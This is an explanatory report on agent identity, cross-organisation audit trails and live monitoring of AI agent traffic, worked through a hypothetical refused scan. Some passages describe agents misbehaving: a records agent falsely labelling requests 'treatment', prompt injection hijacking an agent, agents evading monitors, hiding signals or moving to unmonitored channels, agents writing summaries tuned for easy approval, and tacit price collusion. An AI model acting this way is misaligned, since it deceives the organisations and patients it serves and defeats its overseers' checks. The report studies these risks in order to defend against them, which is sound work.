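The proposals by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness are drafts, which companies don't have to follow. Flanagan reports that agent identity came up at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco, in two working groups and in a session on tracing delegation called AUDIT. That session was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject has enough support for its own working group.

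### What A2A leaves to the login

Version 1.0 of A2A still leaves identity to the HTTP header, as the A2A Protocol project's 2025 guidance did. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* (a copy of the later guidance) and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* confirm this.

It is reasonable to send credentials outside the messages, since OAuth tokens normally travel that way and companies don't want credentials scattered through archived messages. But A2A also accepts static API keys and basic passwords. Two companies can follow the protocol correctly while one of them uses a single key for all its agents. The other company then can't tell those agents apart or see whom they are acting for.

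AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that when a task pauses for authorisation, the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If Cole approves "access to records" at 10:21, the hospital can prove that she approved something, but may not be able to prove whether she meant one patient's notes or everyone's. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, argues that permissions should apply to a task instead of to an agent in general. It has an interest in that solution, but the specification does leave these questions open.

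Asking Cole more often would not necessarily help. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this by flooding someone's phone with login prompts until the person accepts one. If Cole clicked "allow" by reflex, the request would be approved in her name with little thought from her.

### NIST's work on agent identity

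NIST is trying to apply existing identity standards to these problems. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could do this. The project would distinguish agents from people, link agents to specific users, tie each action to the agent that took it, and track where an agent's prompts and data came from. Booth and colleagues also asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a way that nobody can alter. Even in such a log, an agent's account of its intent could be inaccurate.

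The project covers enterprise agents, where a company has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, although later rounds could cover public-facing agents. Starting with enterprise agents is sensible, since companies haven't yet solved the problem internally, where it is easier. But this scope leaves out the retailer's agent that finds a furniture maker on the open web and the clinic that gets a query from a stranger.

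The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In its August post, which drew on the public comments, NIST argued that companies can already use established standards for much of the work. In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance on how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The second post in the series, on the principles behind a lasting design, followed in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The agent project plans to produce a practice guide, which would help companies that want to use it but would not require any company to do so.

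### A true name and a disputed purpose

Health networks have had verified members for years, but they still rely on those members to state their purpose truthfully. A request on a US exchange network carries a code for its purpose, such as treatment or payment. The code matters because US privacy law lets a provider share records for treatment without the patient's written authorisation, and the networks generally expect members to answer treatment requests. The software at the clinic receiving the request can check that the code is valid, but not that anyone is treating the patient.

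In January 2026, Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, and several health-care providers sued Health Gorilla and some of the companies it had connected to these networks. The plaintiffs allege that the defendants improperly obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to need them for treatment, and that some of the records were meant for lawyers looking for clients.

A doctor who treats a patient usually produces new notes, test results or prescriptions, which other members can then request. According to the complaint, some of the supposed providers took in records on a large scale and sent back documents of little clinical value to give the impression of treatment. The alleged pattern has little to do with faulty credentials, and any single request for records might have looked ordinary.

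GuardDog, one of the defendants, agreed in March to a stipulated judgment, whose terms the parties negotiated themselves. Anything GuardDog conceded in it binds only GuardDog. Health Gorilla denies the allegations against it, and GuardDog's judgment did not decide them or establish that Health Gorilla knew what its clients were doing.

Verified identity was still useful here, because an overseer needs requests to carry a stable name to notice that one requester takes thousands of records and returns almost nothing. Agents that used a new identity for every task would be much harder to catch this way, unless each identity could be traced to a lasting company. Even then, someone could register a new company and start again.

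An agent might state a false purpose even if no person chose to lie. Under US rules, an insurer deciding whether to approve a scan is engaged in payment, not treatment. Suppose the records agent, instructed to get the notes, finds that clinics ignore many payment requests but answer nearly all treatment requests, so it starts to label every request "treatment". The clinic would then receive a valid token from a real company with a false purpose attached. AGNTCY makes the general point that an agent with a legitimate objective can find an illegitimate way to achieve it.

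### Why silence doesn't identify an enemy

Identification friend or foe (IFF), the military's coded radio check, has the opposite problem. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the codes, but a failure to reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy.

How much weaker depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile aircraft pass a missile battery, and 2% of the friendly ones fail to reply. About 20 of the 21 silent aircraft will be friendly. If ten friendly and ten hostile aircraft passed instead, about 98% of the silent ones would be hostile. The equipment is equally reliable in both cases, so a crew can't tell from the IFF alone how likely a silent aircraft is to be hostile.

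In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure.

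Besides the missing reply, the board found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the crew's training had not focused enough on false alarms. The battery did not have all its communications equipment, so it had a poorer view of the air traffic around it. A transponder reply could have corrected the computer's mistake, and without one the crew had little other information to rely on.

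In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The Air Force's accident investigation board found that the helicopters were using an identification friend or foe (IFF) code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone, because nobody had told their crews to use a different one inside it. The lead F-15 pilot briefly received a friendly reply on another, encrypted mode, but further checks got no response. The pilots flew past for a visual check and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

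A US radar plane was controlling the area, and its crew had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier in the flight, but they didn't warn the F-15 pilots. Agents at different companies could easily fail in the same way. The hospital may know a request is genuine while the clinic sees only an unfamiliar tool operator. IFF problems also contributed to the cruiser USS Gettysburg shooting down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

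Similarly, a request without a valid agent credential may come from an attacker, an older agent, or a legitimate one whose token has just expired. The OpenID Foundation recommends that systems "fail closed", or refuse any request when they can't verify the chain of trust behind it. Refusal would cause some delay for a routine knee scan, but it could do much more harm to an unconscious patient in an emergency department, so the clinic also needs another way to check, such as phoning the hospital. Staff have no reason to make that call if the system can only label requests "trusted" or "hostile".

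### What a verified identity establishes

If every check succeeds, the clinic knows that the requester held a particular key and that an issuer it trusts links that key to a particular company. With a delegation token, the clinic also knows whom the issuer believes the agent was acting for and what permission the issuer granted. That is enough to direct a question or a lawsuit to the right company, and to exclude the company from the network if necessary.

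A valid token does not show that an agent will behave well. An attacker could hijack the records agent by prompt injection, placing text in its input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions, and the agent would still present the same valid token. Similarly, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the signature on an agent card shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is safe or reliable. In the scan case, the insurer would still have refused even if every agent had proved its identity, because the records agent misread "recent".

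The clinic can test a stated purpose only against a fact that the requester doesn't control. If a hospital claims to be treating the patient, the clinic could ask the patient, or look for a referral that its own physiotherapist wrote. If an insurer claims to be deciding on a scan, the hospital should have a matching request from the same morning.

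## Audit trails that cross organisations

The hospital appeals against the refused scan, and an investigator has to find out why the insurer's agent counted less than three weeks of physiotherapy. The evidence is spread across the hospital, the insurer, the records company, the tool operator and the clinic. Each may keep an audit trail, a lasting record of who did what, when and on whose authority. The investigator needs to be able to link the entries across all five trails.

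### What an audit entry contains

The insurer's entry for its request to the records company might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:20:02Z",
  "organization": "Example Insurance",
  "agent": "approval-agent",
  "softwareVersion": "3.2",
  "onBehalfOf": "d.cole",
  "authority": "token-5c1",
  "action": "request-notes",
  "subject": "member 8841",
  "sentTo": "Example Records Ltd",
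  "task": "rec-305",
  "outcome": "accepted",
  "trace": "7c1e",
  "step": "b4",
  "previousStep": "a1"
}
```

The time is useful only if the organisations synchronise their clocks. If the clinic's clock ran ten seconds slow, its answer would appear to come before the question. The "authority" field refers to the delegation token without copying it, because a thief could use a live token found in a log. The software version matters because the insurer may have replaced its agent by the time anyone investigates.

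Software should write each audit entry when the action happens, because a model questioned later can give a plausible but false explanation. People also misremember. Crew members of the cruiser USS Vincennes remembered an Iranian airliner descending towards them in 1988, but the ship's data tapes showed it climbing.

A2A Protocol's 2025 guidance recommends that both sides log task and trace identifiers, and keep audit trails for events such as new tasks, critical state changes and access to sensitive data. It doesn't define a format for the entries, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that an investigator has to convert to a common format before comparing them.

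### How trace context joins the entries

The last three fields of the entry are trace context, the identifiers that let an investigator join log entries from different systems. The web standards body W3C defines a common format for sending them in an HTTP header. The hospital's software generates a random identifier for the whole request and another for its own step. The insurer's software keeps the first, records the second as the previous step's, and creates a new identifier for its own step. Each later organisation's software does the same.

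Suppose the records company passed the identifiers on but kept no log. The investigator could then assemble this, with the identifiers shortened:

| Time | Organisation | Logged action | Trace | Step | Previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20:00 | Hospital | Asked the insurer to approve an MRI scan | 7c1e | a1 | none |
| 10:20:02 | Insurer | Asked the records company for "recent" notes | 7c1e | b4 | a1 |
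| ? | Records company | No log | ? | ? | ? |
| 10:20:05 | Tool operator | Searched for notes since 1 November | 7c1e | d2 | c9 |
| 10:20:06 | Clinic | Returned the notes it found | 7c1e | e7 | d2 |

The tool operator's entry lists c9 as the previous step, but no log contains c9, so the investigator knows an entry is missing. The entries on either side also help narrow down the mistake. The insurer asked for "recent" notes and the tool operator received a search from 1 November, so the date came from the records company.

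The reason for the date is lost. The records agent may have taken "recent" to mean 30 days, the company may have set 30 days as its default, or prompt injection may have changed the search.

The investigator also has to find the tool operator, whose name the insurer never knew. In this case the patient can name the clinic, which recorded the operator's name in its log. An investigator with only the hospital's and insurer's logs could trace what happened only as far as the records company.

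Even this partial reconstruction works only if the records company passes on the trace identifier. The W3C standard lets a company start a new trace at the edge of its network, partly to protect its systems from outsiders' data. If the records company did this, the tool operator's and clinic's entries would carry a different identifier from the insurer's, and the investigator would have to match them by time and patient number. That might work for one scan, but it would be unreliable if the records company handled thousands of requests a minute.

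Engineers mainly use tracing to find slow or broken services, so they often keep only a sample of requests and delete it after a few weeks. An audit trail has to include every consequential action, so a company that switches on tracing doesn't automatically have an audit trail.

### The odds of recovering a whole chain

Small gaps in record-keeping add up over a long chain. Suppose each of the five organisations has a 90% chance of keeping a record that the investigator can join to the others, and that these chances are independent. The chance of recovering the whole chain is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten organisations it falls to 35%. For a 90% chance of recovering all five records, each organisation would need about a 98% chance of keeping a record that can be joined to the others.

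Messages between organisations are more likely to survive, because the sender and receiver can each keep a copy. The investigator loses an exchange only if both fail to. With the same 90% figure, there is a 96% chance that at least one copy of every exchange survives. This is a reason to require both ends to log each message, but such a rule doesn't help with anything that happened inside a single company, such as the choice of 1 November.

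The 90% figure is only an illustration, and real failures may not be independent. If all five organisations used the same logging service, one outage could remove every copy.

### Health care's audit standards

Health care has had rules for audit trails for more than twenty years. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule doesn't list the fields to record or set how often someone must examine the records.

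A profile called Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA), from the standards group IHE, supplies much of that detail. Two systems first exchange certificates, so that each can verify the other machine's identity. They also synchronise their clocks. When one sends a patient's record to the other, both write an audit entry in a common format and send it to a separate repository, where the systems' ordinary users can't change it. ATNA authenticates machines, so each organisation still has to identify its own users correctly.

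FHIR has two relevant record types. An AuditEvent describes who took part in an action, which records they used, for what purpose and with what result. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, including who created it, on whose behalf and from which sources.

In the scan case, the clinic could write an AuditEvent showing that it gave the tool operator some physiotherapy notes at 10:20. That would help an investigator, but not the hospital's staff. If the insurer had attached a Provenance record to its refusal, listing the notes it had used, the staff could have seen at once that the October notes were missing. FHIR makes this possible but doesn't generally require it.

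### Whether anyone reads hospital logs

The best survey of hospitals' audit logs is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013). The office, the US health department's watchdog, sent a questionnaire to 864 hospitals that had received federal money for adopting electronic records, and 95% replied. The survey is old and the office didn't check the answers, but the questions covered how hospitals used their logs as well as whether they had them.

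Nearly all the hospitals had a working log: 96% reported that theirs was always on, and all recorded the date, time and user. They were weaker on the details that would matter most for agents:

| Detail in the audit log | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Export of a record | 81% |
| Import of a record | 79% |
| Original author, when someone enters data on another person's behalf | 67% |
| Someone switching off the log | 61% |
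| Method of entry, such as typing, copying or automation | 44% |

About a fifth of hospitals didn't log when a record left or arrived. More than half couldn't tell from the log whether a person had typed an entry or software had added it.

Some 44% of hospitals also reported that they could delete their logs, 33% that they could switch them off and 11% that they could edit them, though they generally limited these powers to administrators or suppliers. All four software suppliers that the office interviewed said nobody could switch off the logs in their products, but one added that a programmer could.

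Most hospitals (95%) reported analysing their logs, but the office found that none of the eight it visited used them to look for fraud. Staff looked for privacy breaches, such as an employee opening the record of a celebrity or relative. Hospitals blamed a shortage of staff, poor training and difficulty interpreting the data. A hospital that checks only for privacy breaches by its own employees is unlikely to notice the pattern of requests alleged in the Health Gorilla case.

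Software can narrow the search. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for a reason for each entry in an access log from the University of Michigan Health System. For example, an appointment between a doctor and a patient would explain why the doctor opened the patient's record. Their method explained over 94% of accesses. In a log of a million accesses, that could still leave almost 60,000 for someone to check, and even an explained access may be improper. The method also relies on the hospital's own appointments and staff lists, which would explain little about a query from another company's agent.

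Patients might spot improper access if they could see who had used their records. HIPAA lets them request a list of disclosures, but it exempts those made for treatment, payment and health-care operations, which account for most disclosures. In 2009 Congress told the health department to end that exemption for electronic records. The department proposed a rule in 2011 that would also have given patients a report of everyone who had opened their electronic record. Hospitals objected to the cost and to naming their staff, and in 2018 the department said it intended to withdraw the proposal. It has still not carried out Congress's instruction. In the 2013 survey, only 9% of hospitals offered any of a group of features that included showing patients who had received or opened their records.

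### Finding the faulty step in agents' logs

Even with a complete log, the investigator has to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and several groups have tested how well language models can do it.

The experiments began in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original experiments, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

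Results have since improved considerably. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn each log into a graph of which steps reused earlier results, then had a model work backwards through the graph from the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) had a model check whether agents correctly used the information they received. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model and the software around it together.

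Two newer datasets offer harder or larger tests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with the agents' full inputs and outputs. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The table shows the highest accuracy that Bakish, Guo, Su and their colleagues report, including results from methods they used for comparison.

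| Dataset | Errors | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | Natural | 71% | 55% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | Natural | 72% | 31% | Bakish and colleagues (agent), Guo and colleagues (step) |
| *Who&When Pro*, Magentic-One runs only | Inserted | 84% | 81% | Guo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 71% | 38% | Su and colleagues |

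The 81% is a poor guide to real investigations. The best step accuracy was 31% on the hand-crafted Who&When runs, which also came from Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft. An inserted error gives a run one definite cause, while a natural failure may have several. People also find natural failures difficult to diagnose. Chen and colleagues' annotators initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

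Part of the 31% may reflect a flaw in the data. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 45% of the hand-crafted failures ended when a model provider's content filter caused a crash. The surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced, so a label that identifies one agent as the cause can't describe these failures.

A model with 71% accuracy would still misidentify the agent at fault in almost three cases out of ten. That is accurate enough to help an investigator decide whose records to read first, but not to decide which company should pay. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they tested.

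Missing information makes failures much harder to trace. Chen and colleagues tested the same method with and without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Without them, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. An investigator who has only the messages between companies is in a similar position, because those messages are mostly the agents' outputs. Rerunning the failed system with changes raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, but an outside investigator usually can't rerun another company's agent.

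A better log format can also help, but how much depends on the model. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without adding any information. Step accuracy rose from 21% to 48% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 46% to 49% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Better models seem to need less help with messy logs, but they can't recover information that was never logged.

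Trace context also doesn't show where information went wrong. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent then misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A record of which step used which result would connect the two steps without revealing the error. Guo and colleagues found that using such connections alone gave mixed results, but checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to step accuracy. The mistake over "recent" is the same kind of error, so an investigator needs the wording of the request as well as its identifiers.

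These experiments all used logs that researchers could collect in one place. Accuracy would probably be lower for a chain of five companies whose logs had different formats and missing segments.

### Signed log segments

An investigator who has all five segments must also be able to trust them. For organisations that share rules, Reid and colleagues propose a federated audit infrastructure, in which each organisation records its own part of the chain. The design has three elements:

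1. A shared identity system links every agent to a principal that any participant can verify.
2. Each participant signs the records of its own agents' actions. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
3. A shared log is tamper-evident, so participants can tell whether someone has altered it.

A hash chain is a common way to make a log tamper-evident. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the records company later changed its 10:20 entry, the hash in the next entry would no longer match it.

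The company could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so it also has to give the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. If it did so every hour, it could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of its log. The 44% of hospitals that could delete their logs would still be able to do so, but others would notice.

Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record commits the participant to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. If the records company signed an entry recording a search from 1 October, and the tool operator's signed entry showed 1 November, the signatures alone wouldn't reveal who was lying.

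The tool operator could settle the dispute if the records company's software had signed the search request itself and the operator had kept the signed copy. Signing helps only with messages that another party receives, so nobody outside the records company can confirm its account of what its agent considered before choosing the date.

Hash chains don't prevent omissions either, since a company that never writes an entry leaves no break in its chain. The investigator would have to spot the missing entry from other companies' logs, as with step c9.

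The design also depends on an agreement about who runs the identity system and the shared log, and agents that meet on the open web have no such agreement.

### The privacy cost of full logs

Full logs would help the investigator most, but they would also contain the patient's notes and the internal details that A2A's opacity principle lets companies keep private. If the five organisations put their logs in one place, they would create a new collection of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. Under A2A's guidance, developers should leave unnecessary sensitive information out of exchanges, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that investigators most need agents' inputs, which are often the most sensitive part.

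Organisations can reduce the risk in four main ways, each of which costs the investigator something.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Store hashes instead of content | The content, if outsiders can't guess it | Everything, unless someone kept the original |
| Redact sensitive details | Names, numbers and other details the filter finds | Any evidence the filter removes |
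| Restrict access | Content from people without permission | Time, and the need for the owner's cooperation |
| Delete after a set period | Old content | Evidence in cases that come to light late |

Hashes let the investigator check that the notes the insurer produces are the ones it received, without putting the notes in the shared log. But a plain hash of a short number offers little protection, because anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers and find the one that matches member 8841. Adding a long secret value before hashing prevents this.

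**Redaction** can remove evidence along with private details. Filters for health data often strip out exact dates because these can help identify a patient. Such a filter could have deleted 1 November, the one detail that explains the refusal. Reid and colleagues describe a partial solution in which an agent works only with placeholders such as "CUSTOMER_ID", and separate software inserts the real values each recipient may see. The agent's log would then contain no real customer number to redact, and the search date could stay. Free-text notes would still need protection, since a description of an injury can identify someone without a name.

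Access rules preserve the most evidence because they limit who can read the content without changing it. But they only work if someone outside the company has a right to ask for access. In the 2013 hospital survey, 96% of the hospitals that gave outsiders access to patient records did not let them see the audit logs. A regulator or court may be able to compel access, but a hospital that wants to know why its patient can't have a scan may not be able to.

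The organisations could combine these methods by sharing only an index of identifiers, times, company names and hashes, while each keeps the content under its own access rules. The investigator would use the index to find the records company and the tool operator, then ask them for the relevant entries. The index needs access rules too, because an outsider who sees that a patient's insurer contacted a cancer clinic may be able to guess the diagnosis.

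Retention limits are hardest to set when an audit trail crosses several organisations, because the shortest limit can determine how much of the trail survives. In the hospital survey, 67% of respondents kept audit logs indefinitely, while 5% kept them for a year or less. The EU AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If the clinic, insurer and hospital kept their logs for six years but the records company and tool operator deleted theirs after 30 days, an investigator who started in January would still find the insurer's request for "recent" notes, but might never learn how its supplier had interpreted "recent".

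## Live monitoring of agent traffic

Live monitoring checks messages while the work is still under way. An audit trail could explain in January why the insurer refused the scan, but the patient needed it in December. If the records company had monitored its agent's tool calls live, it could have stopped the search from 1 November before the insurer counted any notes.

### How a gateway checks a message

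*GatewayBench* (2026), a comparison of seven gateway products for MCP, describes a gateway as the single endpoint between an agent and the servers that provide its tools. A gateway can limit which tools the agent finds out about, as well as check the calls it makes. At the records company, the faulty search could reach the gateway with these headers:

```text
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
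Mcp-Name: find_clinic_notes
Mcp-Param-Since: 2026-11-01
```

The July 2026 revision of MCP requires the agent's software to copy the method and the tool's name into the headers. The tool's developer can also mark individual arguments for copying, such as the start date here. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, explains that a gateway previously had to parse each request's whole body to find these details. That took a lot of computation and broke easily, so in most cases Körbächer had seen, companies never wrote rules that depended on them. Ordinary web infrastructure can now apply a rule such as "no more than ten database queries per customer per minute". The gateway still has to reject requests in older MCP versions or inspect their bodies, because nothing guarantees that their headers match their contents.

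The check could then proceed in five steps:

1. The gateway parses the call and finds the tool's name and the date.
2. It compares them with the company's policy, which might require a search for treatment notes to go back at least 90 days. This search goes back only 30.
3. If a call breaks no fixed rule, a statistical or language model scores how unusual it is, for example by how many patients the agent has looked up in the past hour.
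4. If the score is high enough, the gateway alerts a reviewer.
5. If the call breaks a strict rule, the gateway blocks it.

A monitor can also do something between alerting and blocking. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes one that can change a call before passing it on, or ask a person to confirm it. The gateway could have changed the start date to 2 September. The insurer would then have received all six weeks of notes, but might also have received September notes it didn't need. Unless the gateway recorded the change, nobody would learn that the agent misreads "recent".

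Tools that share a standard call format can still name and define their arguments differently. One tool might label the start date "since", another might label it "from", and a third might take a number of days to count back. To apply one policy to all three, the gateway needs a table that maps each tool's arguments to shared meanings. *AEGIS* (2026) used a language model to build such a table in advance. Calls to tools missing from the table fell outside the policy, so a company using this design would need to know how many calls went unchecked.

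A fixed rule could not have caught the ambiguity in the insurer's A2A request for "recent" notes. A monitor would need a language model to do that, and running a capable one on every message is expensive. AI developers face the same cost when they monitor their own internal agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), they often run cheap monitors on most traffic and save stronger ones for riskier activity. This works only if the sorting rules identify the risky activity. The developers don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, so outsiders can't judge how well the approach works.

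### Activity outside the monitored channel

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compared 15 routes by which an agent can act with eight places to put a check. A gateway could read the full content of a tool call, but it covered few of the routes. A check deep in the operating system could in principle cover nearly all of them, but it recorded events such as a file being opened, without showing which task the file was for. The one such product the paper tested also covered less than its position allowed. No single place gave both broad coverage and enough information to judge an action, so a company needs checks in more than one place.

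An agent may also move to a channel that its owner doesn't monitor. Reid and colleagues describe how another party could persuade an agent to continue an exchange through an outside service. Even on a monitored channel, agents may write in a form that people can't follow. Training agents for efficiency could unintentionally move them away from ordinary language, and agents could hide signals in text that looks normal. Reid and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the agents it watches, because the agents could learn to evade the monitor.

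One proposal is to attach a readable summary to each hand-off, listing the sender, the recipient and the task. This would save a reviewer from piecing the exchange together, but the summary could be inaccurate, so the reviewer would sometimes have to check it against the message.

### The alternatives to a common protocol

Companies can connect their agents without a common protocol, and some of the alternatives give certain parties a better view.

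The hospital and the insurer could build a private integration in which every request for notes must include a start date. This could be easier for them to monitor than A2A, which allows free text. But a hospital that deals with 40 insurers this way might need 40 sets of checks.

The hospital's agent could instead log in to the insurer's website and fill in the form on the screen, as a clerk would. The hospital could record the pages and clicks, but its monitor would have to interpret pictures of the screen instead of reading fields. The insurer would be worse off, because it might not know that an agent was involved. Payment companies have started to deal with this problem. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise purchases made by agents.

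On a single vendor's closed platform, the vendor runs all the agents and carries all their messages, so it could follow the scan request from the hospital to the search tool without asking anyone else for records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how ownership affects what a company can monitor. Anthropic could analyse whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but only individual tool calls from agents that other companies built on its models, because it had no reliable way to link their requests into sessions. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated.

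| Arrangement | Who has the best view | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Common protocol | Each company, on its own links | Hand-offs further down the chain |
| Private integration | The two companies that built it | The same hand-offs, and patterns across different formats |
| Agent using a website | The agent's owner | Whether the visitor is an agent or a person |
| Closed platform | The vendor | Anything that leaves the platform |

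A website's operator can monitor agents much better when they use a common protocol than when they work through the screen. A common protocol is also better for monitoring than private integrations once a company has many partners. A closed platform can give an even more complete view, but mainly to the vendor. Customers see what the vendor chooses to show them, and the vendor has a commercial reason not to publicise faults in its own agents. A regulator with the power to demand the vendor's records might still prefer the closed platform, because it would have only one company to ask.

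### Patterns that no single company can see

Suppose that a company's agent requests 40 patient records from each of 500 clinics in one day. If each clinic's monitor raises an alert at 100 records, no clinic will get an alert, although the company has collected 20,000 records. Honest mistakes can spread unnoticed in the same way. A hospital may see only one puzzling refusal, while the records agent involved may be misreading "recent" for every insurer it serves.

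Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, but it can also arise within one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm with 45 customer-service agents in three departments, each with its own monitoring system. Every agent looks normal to its own department, and the problem is visible only when someone compares all three.

Some patterns don't involve any messages between agents. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate. Although they were not language models, AI agents that set prices could also learn that competitors match every price cut, and stop cutting prices. A gateway that read every message between the sellers would detect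 nothing wrong, so a monitor would have to compare their prices instead.

Pooled monitoring would need more than a message format. In the clinic example, all 500 clinics must record the requesting company under the same name, or nobody can add up the totals. They must also agree to report. Sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to volunteer the evidence, so Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement governing a shared marketplace require participants to contribute data.

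Each clinic could report the requester's name, the stated purpose and the number of records it released that hour, without sharing any medical notes. Similarly, in a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Price data should go to an outside body, because competitors could collude more easily if they saw each other's current prices.

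Someone must also have the authority to act on the pooled data. A marketplace can suspend a seller's agent, and a health network can suspend a member. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, nobody can stop an agent that belongs to someone else or require agents' owners to submit reports. A common protocol would make the reports easier to combine, but the participants would still need to agree to produce them.

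### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a monitor checks one million messages a day, of which ten are harmful. It detects 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor catches 99% of harmful messages, but only about one alert in a hundred is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more harmful message every ten days. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to about 0.001%.

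Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 84 hours a day, which would require more than ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A company with three reviewers could give each alert less than a minute and a half. It could instead block every flagged message automatically, but that would stop about 1,000 legitimate messages a day, some of which might be urgent requests for treatment.

A second, stronger monitor could reduce the load. Suppose it checked only the flagged messages and passed on 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 59 alerts a day, nine of them real, and could review them in about five hours. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the harmless messages that the first monitor wrongly flags are likely to be the ones the second is most prone to flag too.

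The 99% figure is also an assumption, because a company can measure detection only on the kinds of harm it has thought to test, and an attacker can look for other kinds.

### How much people can review

In the original example with one monitor, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would let every harmful message through.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this sort of work also makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated requests for approval wear down users' attention, much like the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. Users also get less practice at the underlying task, which makes them less able to recognise mistakes. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for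 the rare emergencies in which they are most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. They base this argument on earlier research rather than an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from people who use AI to write or program, and professional reviewers with training and fixed shifts might do better.

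Anthropic's data on experienced users are more encouraging. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

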